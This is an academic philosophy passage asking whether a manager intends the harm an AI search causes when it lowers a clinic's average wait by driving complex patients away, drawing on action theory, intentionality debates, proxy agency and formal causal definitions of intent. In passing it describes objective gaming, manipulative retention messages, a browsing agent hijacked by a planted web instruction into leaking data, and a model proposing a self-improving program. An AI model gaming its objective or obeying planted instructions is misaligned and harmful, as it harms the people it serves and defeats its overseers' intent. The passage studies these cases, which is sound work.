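A principal might tell the system to lower the average "by any means at all". This may only be emphasis, but the principal could also mean it, having considered that the best plan might harm patients and decided to accept it even so. Such a principal cannot complain that plan B went beyond what they were willing to do. They resemble Maxwell, because they have a conditional intention to lower the average by harming patients if that works best. They did not intend the long booking form in particular, but people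 would object to plan B even if it harmed patients in some other way.

Most people who say "by any means" have probably not thought this far. If the principal never thought of harm to patients, the phrase removes a limit but does not mean that the principal intends such harm. Using it may still be reckless or negligent.

We could try to find the unstated limits by asking what the manager would have said about plan B beforehand. The answer is good evidence of what the manager was willing to do, but poor evidence of what the manager intended. A callous manager might have approved plan B at once if asked but, like the manager in the story, never have thought of it. This readiness to approve the plan reflects badly on the callous manager, but it played no part in the choice of objective, so the callous manager did not intend the departure either.

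### Reaching the goal by an unexpected route

If the manager never imagined plan B, we might even doubt that the manager lowered the average wait intentionally. The doubt comes from cases like that of the nervous signaller, whose intention to shake caused the shaking in the wrong way. Philosophers call these cases deviant causal chains. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and knows that loosening his grip would do that. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally.

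In another of Davidson's cases, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. This time the man acts intentionally when he fires the gun, but it seems wrong to say that he killed the victim intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes one solution, which is that a result is intentional only if it comes about roughly as the person planned, and the man did not plan a stampede.

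The manager had not planned for the complex cases to leave, but had planned to let the search find a way to lower the average, and it found one. A closer parallel to the pigs would be a search that overloaded the clinic's computers and took down the booking page, so that only patients with routine complaints bothered to phone. The average would then have fallen because the manager ran the search, but not through any plan that the search found.

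Other philosophers ask whether the behavior was sensitive to circumstances. The climber would have let go in the same way if the rope had been stickier, but a working search adjusts. If the people with complex cases had been willing to complete any form, plan B would have scored 28 minutes, and the search would have chosen plan A. Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues for giving up causal theories of action and identifying agency by control. The manager had some control over the average through the search, as a person controls the temperature of a room through a thermostat. On all these views, it is reasonable to say that the manager lowered the average intentionally.

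Succeeding intentionally may also require more than luck. Mele argues that someone can follow their plan and get the right answer without having given it intentionally, like a student who answers at random in a rush to finish a test. *What have I done?* argues instead that anyone who intentionally enters a lottery and wins has won it intentionally, however small the chance. The disagreement matters for a principal who gets lucky with an unreliable search, but it matters less at the clinic, where the search compares averages well.

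It is hard to say how far an actual route may depart from the expected one. Bernstein, in *Deviant Causation and the Law*, points out that even the best planner does not know the precise second, spot or manner of a death. In one of her cases, Jane shoots at Jacintha, and the bullet bounces off a slab of marble before killing her. Bernstein thinks Jane is arguably still culpable for the death. In another, an assassin's shot misses but wakes a second assassin, sent by a different agency, who shoots the victim. The victim dies from a gunshot, much as the first assassin planned, yet Bernstein thinks the first assassin is guilty only of an attempt. Similarity between the planned and actual routes is therefore not enough to make someone culpable for the death.

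There is also no obvious way to measure a departure from the plan. Bernstein imagines Maya, who plans to poison Tegan at 10 p.m. as storm clouds roll in, but runs late and pushes Tegan off a balcony at 10.45 under a clear sky. Nobody can say exactly how far this departs from what Maya planned. Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* defends Davidson's view that it is hopeless to try to specify the right sort of causal route.

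But we don't need an exact measure to see that, if Jane killed Jacintha intentionally, she did so through a bounce she did not intend. A person can therefore reach an end intentionally through a step they never had in mind. Likewise, the manager may have intentionally started the search and intentionally lowered the average without intending the departure that connected the two.

We can also ask whether the manager got the intended result. Bernstein separates unexpected routes from unexpected outcomes, as when Jane puts a slow poison in Jacintha's toothpaste and Jacintha chokes on the toothpaste instead. Jacintha dies, but her death is not the sort that Jane planned. The average wait at the clinic fell, as the manager intended. But if the manager also intended all the patients to be seen sooner, that part of the intention failed, because the complex cases were not seen at all.

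### No accident, but nobody's aim

The departure, unlike the complaints, made plan B win. That is a reason not to class it with accidents, such as a falling roof tile injuring a passer-by, even if the manager did not intend it.

Chocron and colleagues class the harms caused by two agents as unintentional. A customer-retention agent discovers guilt-laden messages and sends them because they reduce cancellations, which is the result its operator asked for. A browsing agent comes across a planted instruction on a web page and begins leaking data, which serves whoever planted the instruction and does nothing for the agent's operator. A theory that recognises only intended and merely caused harms would miss this difference.

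An objective *selects for* an outcome when a search chooses a plan at least partly because that outcome improves the score. Nobody needs to have the outcome in mind. A gardener might keep seed only from the tallest plants in a crowded bed and, after some years, have a bed full of plants that grow tall by releasing a substance that stunts their neighbours. The gardener never thought of this and plants have no aims, but the stunting is not an accident, because it helped the chosen plants grow tall and the gardener was selecting for height.

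The gardener's case also shows that we can recognise this relation without deciding whether an AI system has intentions. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reports a test by Ward and colleagues under which an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is why it chose one policy over another. The clinic's system might intend the departure by this test, but the manager would not, because the departure was not the manager's reason for choosing the objective.

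A critic might reply that the manager merely caused the patients to leave, and that no further category is needed. On this view, every effect has an explanation, and the explanation of this one happens to involve an average that the manager chose.

The reply doesn't account for what would happen if we blocked the route to the harm. If a programming error in the old form had driven the complex cases away, correcting it would have brought them back. But suppose the manager shortens the form from plan B and runs the search again with the same objective. The average still improves when the complex cases leave, so the search may well find another way to get rid of them, perhaps by making appointments too short for them. To stop this, the manager has to change the objective or add a limit. A person who intends an outcome also looks for another route when one is blocked. Here the search does that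 on the manager's behalf, although the manager doesn't.

The critic can answer that a dammed river also takes another route downhill, and nobody thinks this matters morally. The critic is right that this kind of persistence is a pattern of causes and effects and adds nothing to the manager's state of mind. But the clinic differs from the river because a person chose what the search would pursue. The manager could have chosen a different objective, and the harm advanced the one the manager did choose.

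This makes the manager answerable in a way that a mere cause of the departure, such as the company that sold the software, is not. But the manager is not necessarily as culpable as someone who planned to drive patients away. The gardener's position is similar, and if nobody could have guessed how the plants would change, we would hardly blame the gardener at all. The case for "neither" is therefore convincing as a description of the manager's relation to the harm, but how much the manager is to blame depends on what the manager foresaw or should have foreseen.

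### Approving the plan

In many systems, a person must approve the plan that the search proposes. By all the earlier tests, a manager who reads plan B, understands it and approves it intends the departure as a means. Intending to shorten the wait is no defence, because having one intention doesn't show that a person lacks another. *What have I done?* gives the example of a bicycle ride that the rider intended as exercise, as a test of a new bike and as an attempt at a personal best. The paper also quotes Anscombe's view that the circumstances, and the facts about the means a person chooses, "dictate what descriptions of your intention you must admit".

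Approval does not always require an action. Núñez discusses Harry Frankfurt's example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction and never touches the controls, but is ready to intervene if necessary. If the driver intends the car to reach a certain point, and it does, the intention succeeds even though the driver did nothing to move the car. The manager in the original story is in a similar position after discovering how plan B works. If the manager then leaves the form in place because the average looks good, the manager intends the later departures, though not the earlier ones. A manager who leaves it in place only because head office controls the booking system foresees the later departures without intending them.

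A manager who approves the plan unread does intend to carry out a particular plan, the one on the screen. The lower line of the notation, which was false when the manager only set the objective, is now true of plan B. But the manager intends plan B as "the plan on the screen" and not as "driving the complex cases away", so the original argument still fails. People who sign a contract without reading it are normally bound by its terms, but we don't suppose they intended every one of them. Leaving the plan unread to avoid finding out what is in it is a form of wilful ignorance, which raises further questions.

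Experience can narrow the range of means a person approves when they sign a plan without reading it. Suppose the last ten plans all worked by getting rid of patients, and the manager signs the eleventh unread. If the manager is counting on it to work the same way, the manager intends to get rid of patients by some method or other. If the manager expects it to work the same way but wishes it wouldn't, it is less clear whether the manager intends this. In *R v Jogee*, the UK Supreme Court (2016) held that foreseeing a crime is evidence, sometimes strong evidence, of an intention to assist or encourage it, but is not the same as that intention. By analogy, the ten earlier plans are good evidence of what the manager intended, but do not settle it.

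A manager can also read the plan and misunderstand it, thinking that plan B's long form will make appointments faster by giving doctors better notes. This manager intends the long form but not the departure. The UK Supreme Court said in *Jogee* that intending to assist a crime requires knowledge of any existing facts that make it criminal. Similarly, the manager does not know that people with complex conditions will give up on the form. The manager expected the form to work through better notes, so it is doubtful that the manager intentionally lowered the average by lengthening the form, even though that is how the average fell.

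A manager may understand only part of how a plan works. The plan might include a forecast that 80 patients a day will attend instead of 100. The manager might see from this that the average will fall because fewer people will come, but not know which people will stay away. In that case, the manager intends to keep some patients away without intending to keep away those with complex conditions.

*What have I done?* would judge such cases by public standards. Someone who points a gun at a person's head and pulls the trigger intends to kill, whatever they tell themselves, unless they don't understand guns or have some other unusual belief. Likewise, a manager who has read a clear forecast that 20 people will give up cannot plausibly claim to have approved only a shorter wait. But the exception for not understanding applies much more often when a search has produced the plan. If a plan contains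 thousands of small changes, or its summary calls the new form "streamlined intake", an attentive manager may honestly fail to see how it works. The manager's approval is then weak evidence that they intended to drive anyone away.

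## Whether the search's aims belong to the person

We sometimes credit people with more than they had in mind. A homeowner on holiday sells a house when a lawyer authorised to act for them signs the papers, and a shopping list still expresses its writer's wishes after the writer has forgotten what is on it. These cases suggest two ways to attribute the departure of the complex cases to the manager. Perhaps the search, like the list, has no aims except those the manager gave it, so that whatever it pursues, the manager pursues. Or perhaps the manager authorised the system to act, as the homeowner authorised the lawyer, so that what it does counts as the manager's act.

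### Aboutness and purpose

The idea of lent aims comes from work on intentionality, the philosophers' word for aboutness. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) explain in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The word comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming, and it is easy to confuse with intention. A plan to visit Paris is about Paris, but so are a memory and a photograph of Paris, and neither is a purpose. Similarly, the number the clinic's software calculates is about how long patients wait, but a screen on the wall could show the same number without anyone trying to lower it.

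Some things seem to be about other things only because people use them that way. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), whose definitions broadly follow the philosopher John Searle, calls this derived intentionality. It contrasts this with intrinsic intentionality, which many writers call original and which does not depend on outside interpretation. The ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon because people with beliefs about him use such marks to communicate. The beliefs themselves seem to be about him without anyone interpreting them.

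Searle argued that computers have only derived intentionality. He imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols. Readers outside find the answers sensible, but the person in the room understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the program's answers are.

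The philosopher John Haugeland described the aboutness of artefacts as borrowed. His article with Dennett gives the example of an encyclopedia turned into a question-answering computer system. On this view the system is still a tool, even though users might feel they were talking to a person, and its only goal is the "artificial and derived goal" of answering correctly. A chess computer similarly has the derived goal of beating its opponent. These examples extend the idea of borrowing from aboutness to purposes. Anyone arguing that the manager intended the departure needs that extension.

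### The argument from borrowed aims

The argument might run as follows:

1. The search has no aims of its own. It aims at a low average only because the manager does.
2. The search aims at the departure of the complex cases, as a means to a low average.
3. If a system has only borrowed aims, the person who lent them aims at whatever the system aims at.
4. Therefore, the manager aims at the departure.

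This argument differs from the one about unknown means, which mistakenly replaced one description of the plan with another inside the manager's own intention. Here the search supplies the aim and the manager supposedly inherits it, so it doesn't matter that the manager never thought of the departure.

### What was meant and what was written

The first premise does not specify what the search borrows. Dennett's example of a coin detector shows why this matters. A soft-drink machine enters the same internal state when someone inserts a quarter as it does for some slugs, which are worthless metal discs. Nothing in the machine's physics makes accepting the slug a mistake. The machine counts as a quarter detector, and accepting a slug counts as an error, only because its designers, owners and users want it to accept quarters.

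Dennett then moves the machine to Panama. For some years American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa coins from the same stock as US quarters, and the two were indistinguishable to ordinary vending machines. In Panama the machine works exactly as before, but now accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake.

The clinic's search responds to any fall in the average, much as the machine responds to anything with the size and weight of a quarter. The average falls when doctors see people sooner, but also when sick people give up. If the search's aim derives from what the manager meant, which was a better service, then the departure of 20 patients is like a slug, producing the right response for the wrong reason. Plan B is then a mistake by the manager's standard, so it is hard to see how deriving the search's aim from the manager's could make the departure something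 the manager aimed at.

If the aim derives instead from the formula as written, plan B is a success. But people can write things they don't mean. If an encyclopedia misprints the year of a battle, its editor does not come to believe that year. A defender of the argument could answer that the clinic's formula is not a misprint, since the manager did want a low average. That is true and makes the case less clear, but the manager wanted a low average because it normally goes with a better service, just as the owner of the machine wants objects of a certain weight because they are normally quarters.

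Dennett adds that the machine's purpose in Panama depends on whether anyone chose it for its new job. If the local drinks company picked it because it can detect quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts is a correct detection. If the machine arrived by mistake, its first response means nothing, though its purpose changes once someone notices how useful it is and puts it to work. Similarly, a manager who learned how plan B works and kept the system because it was good at getting rid of awkward patients would give it that purpose. The system's borrowed aims would then include driving patients away, but only because the manager already had that aim.

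### Borrowing an end without the means

According to the third premise, if an end is borrowed, every means to it is borrowed too. A story in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) gives a reason to doubt this. In the story, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a capsule until then. You build a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and keep you safe. You can't predict the conditions it will meet, and other people's robots will compete for the same supplies, so the robot has to work out its own subordinate goals. It might form alliances or spend a century on one project. Another robot might persuade it to stop protecting you.

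You gave the robot the goal of keeping you alive and left it to find the means. Its alliances derive from your wish to survive, in the sense that it would not have made them without that wish. But you do not intend, while asleep, to ally yourself with a particular robot that nobody had built when you climbed into the capsule.

Dennett told the story to make a point about people. He follows the biologist Richard Dawkins in describing living bodies as survival machines that natural selection built for their genes. If the robot's intentionality is derived because someone designed it to protect something else, then ours is derived too. Dennett holds that a remembered shopping list has the same status as a written one, and that there is no deeper, original kind of intentionality. Searle, Jerry Fodor and others hold instead that there is a fact about what a person's thought means, whether or not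 any interpreter could discover it.

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, disputes the comparison with natural selection. If our intentionality derives from selection, then selection must at least partly explain it, as a programmer's design explains what a program's states are about. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that selection only eliminates. On this view, if an animal inherits a useful trait that arose by mutation in its mother, the death of an uncle who lacked the trait does not help explain why the animal has it. Karen Neander replies that selection does help to explain traits when each round builds on the survivors of the last. Nanay's objection concerns what selection can explain, which biologists and philosophers dispute, even though Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, calls the biology behind his view uncontroversial.

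The means in a plan can derive from the search's objective to different degrees, and in some searches hardly at all. Suppose a language model proposed ten plans and plan B was selected because it had the lowest average. The manager's objective explains why plan B was selected, but not why the model proposed a long booking form. The objective has a larger role when a search repeatedly varies its best plans, as AlphaEvolve does. If the form grew by one question in each round because every addition lowered the average, its length would be largely due to the objective.

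The argument from borrowed aims has a false premise whether Dennett or Searle is right about people. If Dennett is right, all human aims are borrowed from our genes, yet they are still ours. A couple who use contraception so that they can afford to travel intend to avoid having children, and nobody thinks their genes intend this. A borrower can therefore have aims that the lender lacks, so the third premise is false. If Searle is right, the second premise is false, because a system with only derived intentionality does not literally aim at anything. Saying that a chess computer wants our queen is a figure of speech, and it can't give the programmer a real desire for the queen. The argument works only if the search is enough of an agent to aim at the departure but not enough of one for that aim to be its own.

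### What language models mean

Language models might seem to have this intermediate status, since they write new plans but learned to do so from human text. Philosophers disagree about whether the text these models write has any meaning of its own.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. Mandelkern and Linzen had suggested that a very slight intention may be enough, such as intending to belong to a community of speakers, and that nobody has clearly shown that models lack it. The paper replies that such an intention might settle which language someone is speaking, but not what they mean by an ambiguous word. In a note, "reduce discharge" could refer to patients going home or fluid from a wound, and a general intention to speak English does not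 settle which. The paper accepts that people can still learn truths from what a model writes. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, also attributes the apparent meaning to human interpretation, and argues that even consciousness would not give a model's words meaning of their own.

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Grindrod proposes asking what makes language meaningful, rather than whether models have meaningful thoughts. Grindrod uses Ruth Millikan's theory, on which a sentence is about something if it does its job by corresponding to how things are. "It is raining" is useful to people because it corresponds to rain. Models produce words by exploiting such correspondences, so their words are meaningful by Millikan's standard. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) responds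 that the theory, even if correct, does not show that a model uses the correspondence intentionally. The paper finds no strong evidence that AI systems have genuine intentionality.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality for both brains and machines. It equates intentionality with having a finite structure that produces correct and independent outputs across some domain, and holds that current language models have such a structure. The paper presents this as a consequence of its account of knowledge. A follower of Searle would probably reject that account too, since the rules in the Chinese room also produce correct answers.

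*Dynamic Derived Intentionality in Large Language Models* (Tortoreto, 2026) presents the view that best fits the argument from borrowed aims. Tortoreto thinks that models have a productive form of derived intentionality that responds to context. This form goes well beyond the intentionality of words on a page but falls short of original intentionality. Tortoreto attributes the shortfall to how current models are built and thinks a different design could in principle overcome it. If this is right, a model could generate new content whose meaning still depends on people.

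But the people it depends on need not include the manager. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that even new text from a model may inherit its meaning from the human writing it learned from, although they think cases where a model seems to refer to something new are hard to explain this way. Steffen Koch traces the names in a model's answers back to the people who used them in the training text. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that such a chain exists and appeals to design intentions instead. On these views, the words "full medical history" in plan B get their meaning from earlier writers or from the system's design, so the manager supplied the objective but very little of what the plan is about.

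### Choosing without wanting

A search may not need to aim at anything to find a harmful plan. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* illustrates this with a story about a model that only predicts text and has no wants or long-term plans. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that would ask the model for ideas, ask it for code to carry out each one, and run the code. The user does not run the program, which in the story could have grown into a large, self-improving system devoted to paperclips. The model proposed the program because it was a good answer to the question, not because it wanted such a system.

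The later stages of the story are speculative, but its main point does not depend on them. The simple search that adds and removes links in a network has no wants, but it keeps whatever raises its score. If the clinic's search is like this, the second premise is only shorthand for saying that the objective selected for the departure. Nothing in the search aimed at the departure, so the manager has no aim to inherit. The manager also cannot excuse the result by saying that the machine turned out to be malicious.

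### Aims that come from training

Training might instead give a system aims in some fuller sense. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, accepts that AI systems can have minimal agency. A minimal agent is distinct from its surroundings and acts in them by itself, according to a goal or norm. An AI system can even set itself sub-goals, but Popa argues that its overall goals belong to the people who design and approve it, and that only more advanced agents, such as adult humans, pursue goals of their own.

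Popa argues against the idea that machines that learn leave a "responsibility gap" because nobody controls or can predict what they do. In one example, a toy robot learns to entertain a child by running around the apartment, and then hits and injures the child. The toy pursued the goal its designers gave it but broke a safety norm that they should have taken into account. Popa therefore traces responsibility to the design, and to any institutions that approved it. Plan B is similar, since it achieved what the manager asked for and ignored something else that mattered. This is a good reason to look to people to explain the harm. But the toy's designers did not intend the collision, so Popa's view supports holding the manager responsible without showing that the manager intended the departure.

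Popa's claim about goals is also less convincing if training produces a tendency that nobody chose. Suppose the system had practised on records from other clinics, where days with fewer patients went more smoothly, and had come to favour plans that reduce the number of patients in the queue. People would have set up the training, but that would not make the resulting tendency their goal. The post about paperclips draws a similar contrast between evolution and people. Evolution gave people an urge to care for their children, but if people explore the stars, they will do so for human reasons and not to spread their genes.

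At the clinic, we could look for such a tendency by correcting the score so that patients who give up count as long waits. A search that was only pursuing the manager's objective would then switch to plan A. If the system could find plan A but still drove the complex cases away, it would be pursuing an aim the manager had not given it. The first premise would then be false, and the manager would be more like an employer whose worker has a private agenda.

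### Acting through someone else

Authorisation could connect the manager to plan B even if the search's aims do not. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, discusses cases where one person or group counts as having done something because of what another does. For example, when a company's lawyers file bankruptcy papers, the company files for bankruptcy. This works only if the company has authorised the lawyers, the lawyers act within certain limits, and the people they deal with recognise the arrangement. If a passer-by announced that the company was bankrupt, that would not count as an announcement by the company.

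Authorising someone else to act can make an act your own even if you did not specifically intend it. Ludwig imagines giving someone a power of attorney to manage his investments as she thinks best. When she sells some shares, Ludwig has sold them. He is intentionally handling his investments through her, but he does not intentionally make that particular sale. Similarly, a club that leaves hiring to its president may hire John Smith and Mary Jones, although the members intended only to hire office staff and may never have heard of either person.

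Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, analyses an action done by proxy as two events, the authorisation and the execution. The principal intentionally authorises the action, and the proxy executes it. Both intend the authorised action, but the principal may not intend the way the proxy carries it out.

If this applies to the clinic, the manager changed the booking rules when the system introduced the new form, even though the manager did not know what was on it. The clinic's trustees may have changed them too, because they had authorised the manager to run the clinic and Ludwig allows for chains of authorisation.

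The manager is less clearly the author of the patients' departure. Selling, hiring and announcing depend on people accepting that a signature or a statement counts as a sale, an appointment or an announcement. Similarly, a rule that patients must list every earlier referral is the clinic's rule only if someone with authority made it. But nobody needs authority to make people give up on a form. The patients' departure is an effect of the rule, and the manager is connected to it as people are to any other effect of their actions. For Garcia-Godinez, the author of an act may have to compensate people for the damage it causes, so authorship could matter a great deal to the 20 patients, but it would not show that the manager intended them to leave.

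### Proxy or instrument

Garcia-Godinez requires a proxy to be an autonomous agent that accepts its role. A dog cannot be a proxy because nobody can authorise it to do anything, although its owner may have to pay for what it damages. Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, makes a related distinction between a gun, which can do its job because of how it is built, and a judge, who can sentence someone only because people accept her as a judge and who has to exercise her own agency in the role.

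According to Garcia-Godinez, a proxy acts because it has accepted an obligation to use its power as the principal authorised. If the sceptics about language models are right, an AI system probably does not meet this standard, since something that means nothing by its words cannot agree to represent anyone. Popa's minimal agency does not seem to be enough either, because a system can pursue a goal without understanding any such obligation. In Garcia-Godinez's own example involving AI, a company subcontracts another firm to install a system that later breaks data protection rules, and he treats the firm, not the system, as the proxy.

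However, the manager can be the author of the new rule even if the system is only an instrument. Ludwig points out that objects can also have functions that depend on acceptance, as banknotes and royal seals do. Passengers who use a railway's ticket machine buy their tickets from the railway, although the machine never agreed to represent anyone. The booking system could issue the clinic's rules in much the same way.

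### Whether plan B was authorised

With a human proxy, authorship depends on the limits of the power the principal granted. In Garcia-Godinez's account, the principal is the author of what the proxy does within those limits and owes compensation to anyone harmed by those actions. If the proxy exceeds those limits, the proxy is the author and must compensate for the damage, though the principal may also be liable for poor supervision.

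People also cannot grant a power they do not have, so they cannot authorise an estate agent to sell a house they do not own. Garcia-Godinez argues that if he ordered Brian to kill Scott, and Brian did so, this would not be killing by proxy, because nobody can authorise a murder. But someone who gives such an order intends the death. So a person can intend what another does without authorising it, and Ludwig can be the author of a share sale he never specifically intended.

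Plan B seems to fall within the manager's instructions, which were to find the plan with the lowest average and carry it out. Whether the manager had the power to adopt it depends on the clinic. A private clinic might be free to treat only routine complaints. If the clinic has a duty to see everyone in its district, its manager has no power to turn complex cases away and so could not have given that power to a proxy.

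The answer may also depend on how we describe what the system did. Garcia-Godinez imagines a company that authorises a spokesperson to announce a policy but does not specify the wording, and the spokesperson uses derogatory language. The company announced the policy, but the specific content may not be attributable to the company. Similarly, a change to the booking form might be attributable to a manager with a duty to see everyone, but a policy of excluding people with complex conditions might not be.

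This is awkward when a machine replaces the proxy. The worse a plan is, the more clearly it goes beyond anything the manager could have authorised, and the less it counts as the manager's act. That is reasonable with a human proxy, who becomes the author of the act by exceeding the authority they were given. But a machine is an instrument and cannot owe compensation or answer for what it did, so nobody would be the author of the policy that excluded the patients.

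They would have a better complaint about supervision, because it concerns what the manager did and failed to do, whether or not the system was a proxy. The manager's knowledge would then matter again. Garcia-Godinez holds that even when there is a genuine proxy, the principal and the proxy normally share the blame for what they do together, but either may have an excuse if they did not know what would happen and were not at fault for not knowing.

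## Formal definitions of intention

Duff's test of failure is whether a plan would still have succeeded if one of its results had not occurred. Computer scientists have written mathematical definitions of intention based on a related question, whether an agent would still have preferred its plan if one of the results had been going to happen anyway. They wrote these definitions partly for machines, but the definitions apply equally to people, so we can apply the same test to both the clinic's search and its manager.

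### Causal models

The definitions rely on causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with rules for how some depend on others. A simple model of the clinic has four variables besides the plan itself, and an arrow means that one thing directly affects another:

- plan → departure of the complex cases → average wait → utility
- plan → average wait
- plan → complaints

The plan is a decision, meaning the agent sets it. Utility is a number that measures how good the result is by the agent's standards. For the search, utility is the negative of the average wait, so that shorter waits score higher.

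To find out what would have happened in other circumstances, we use an intervention. We set a variable by hand, ignoring its usual causes, and let the variables that depend on it follow their usual rules. For example, we can suppose that the 20 complex cases leave under plan A, although nothing in plan A drives them away, and recalculate the average.

A model can describe the world as it is or as the agent believes it to be. The second kind, a subjective model, includes probabilities for anything the agent is unsure of.

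### Would the agent still have done it?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that, roughly, people intend an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action not affected it. To work out what someone would have done, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that people choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

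The simple idea fails when someone has more than one sufficient reason. Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and each death is worth 50 units of utility to him. If either of them were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other. The simple idea therefore implies that he intends neither death.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by considering outcomes in sets. Let *a* be the action, O the variables we are asking about, and REF(*a*) a list of alternative actions. The agent intends to affect O by doing *a* if there is a set of variables O′, which includes O, such that:

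1. EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a*′; O′ = O′(*a*)) for the best alternative *a*′ in REF(*a*), and
2. no smaller set taken from O′ satisfies condition 1.

EU stands for expected utility, and O′(*a*) for the values that the variables in O′ would take if the agent did *a*. In words, some alternative would be at least as good as *a* if it came with these outcomes guaranteed, and every outcome in the set is needed for this to hold. If Louis escapes punishment, planting the bomb is worth 100 units to him. Doing nothing is worth 50 if one death is guaranteed and 100 if both are. The smallest set that makes doing nothing as good as planting the bomb contains both deaths, so he intends to affect both.

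A further definition identifies the result the agent wants. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death, even if the operation causes it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore say that an agent intends to bring about a particular value of the variable O if they intend to affect O, consider that value possible, and would get the highest expected utility from it.

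Whether someone intends an outcome can depend on the list of alternatives. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both results. But suppose everyone expected him to take a different job with the same pay, and we compare his choice only with that one. He would have had the money anyway, so he intends only to impress his girlfriend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right comparison.

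What an agent intends can also depend on which variables the model uses. In the trolley case with the looping track, if the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the person and another for the person's death, the bystander intends the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, the bystander intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate if the bystander cannot imagine the collision without the death. The clinic case involves the same choice, since leaving the queue and going untreated can be modelled as one variable or two. The problem of closeness therefore remains, but it becomes a question about how to build the model.

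The definition sometimes fails to count even an end as intended. For example, a student may study to get good grades, which will lead to a job, and value both. Guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job, so the smallest set contains only the grades, and the definition seems to imply that the student does not intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can correct this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, but only once someone has noticed the problem.

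### Requirements from criminal law

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, takes criminal law as the starting point and lists what a definition should deliver. Several of the requirements bear on delegated searches:

- The agent must have had a choice, and must have foreseen that the action could cause the result.
- The result need not have been likely. An assassin who hits a distant target with a lucky shot still intended to hit it.
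- If an agent intends a result, it also intends the steps that are necessary to reach it.
- What matters is what the agent believed when it acted, whether or not it succeeded.
- An agent intends a future result of its future actions only if it is committed to those actions.

Ashton suggests that an algorithm running on a fixed policy arguably meets the last requirement, because it is already committed to what it will do in situations that have not yet arisen.

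Ashton's own definition of direct intention requires a choice, the ability to observe or infer the result, foresight that the action could cause it, and an aim. The aim may be explicit or implicit, and an implicit aim requires only that the agent had an alternative that was less likely to cause the result. That condition seems too broad. Plan A was less likely to provoke complaints than plan B, so a manager who read and approved plan B would count as directly intending the complaints. Ashton defends the condition with the example of someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head, but in that case the harm is hard to separate from any purpose the shooter could have.

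The definition of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner has the opposite limitation, because it never counts a mere side effect as intended. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton adds a definition of oblique intention, illustrated by a man who blows up his own plane in flight to collect the insurance. He has no wish to kill the passengers but knows that they will die. Suppose an agent does *a* intending some outcome G. The agent obliquely intends a separate side effect S if either of these holds, by the agent's own estimate:

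P(S if the agent does *a*) > C

P(S if the agent does *a* and G occurs) > C

C is a threshold for near-certainty, such as 0.99. The second condition covers cases like an unreliable bomb with a 1.5% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably survive, but they are almost certain to die if the owner gets what he wants. The *Woollin* direction has no such condition. Ashton follows the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales and has proposed asking what the person knew would happen if they succeeded.

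Neither condition involves utility, so both are easier to check than direct intention. They also include trivial side effects. For example, the plane's owner obliquely intends not to go shopping, because he could have gone shopping instead. Ashton admits this is slightly strange.

### Outcomes the agent cannot influence

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) found a fault in the last step of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. For example, a program might recommend videos and score well when the user keeps watching. It scores best when the user falls asleep with the app running, which sometimes happens but which the program cannot bring about. Because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner select the best possible outcome, their definition implies that the program intends the user to "watch" while asleep, and does not intend the ordinary, lower-scoring watching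 that its recommendations cause.

Ward and colleagues correct this by guaranteeing outcomes only in particular circumstances. They also compare policies, meaning rules for what to do in each situation, instead of single actions. An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes an outcome in certain circumstances if, for some alternative policy π′:

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′; Y = Y(π) in circumstances W)

Here Y is a set of variables that includes the outcome, and W gives the circumstances in which each variable is guaranteed. Neither Y nor W may contain anything unnecessary. When the user falls asleep regardless of the recommendation, a guarantee changes nothing, so W excludes those circumstances. Similarly, if a flood keeps the complex cases at home on some days whatever the booking form looks like, the search does not intend their absence on those days.

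Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome under this definition, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. An agent therefore cannot intentionally cause anything it believes it cannot influence. Like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, this one covers only ends and means.

### The search's choice of plan B

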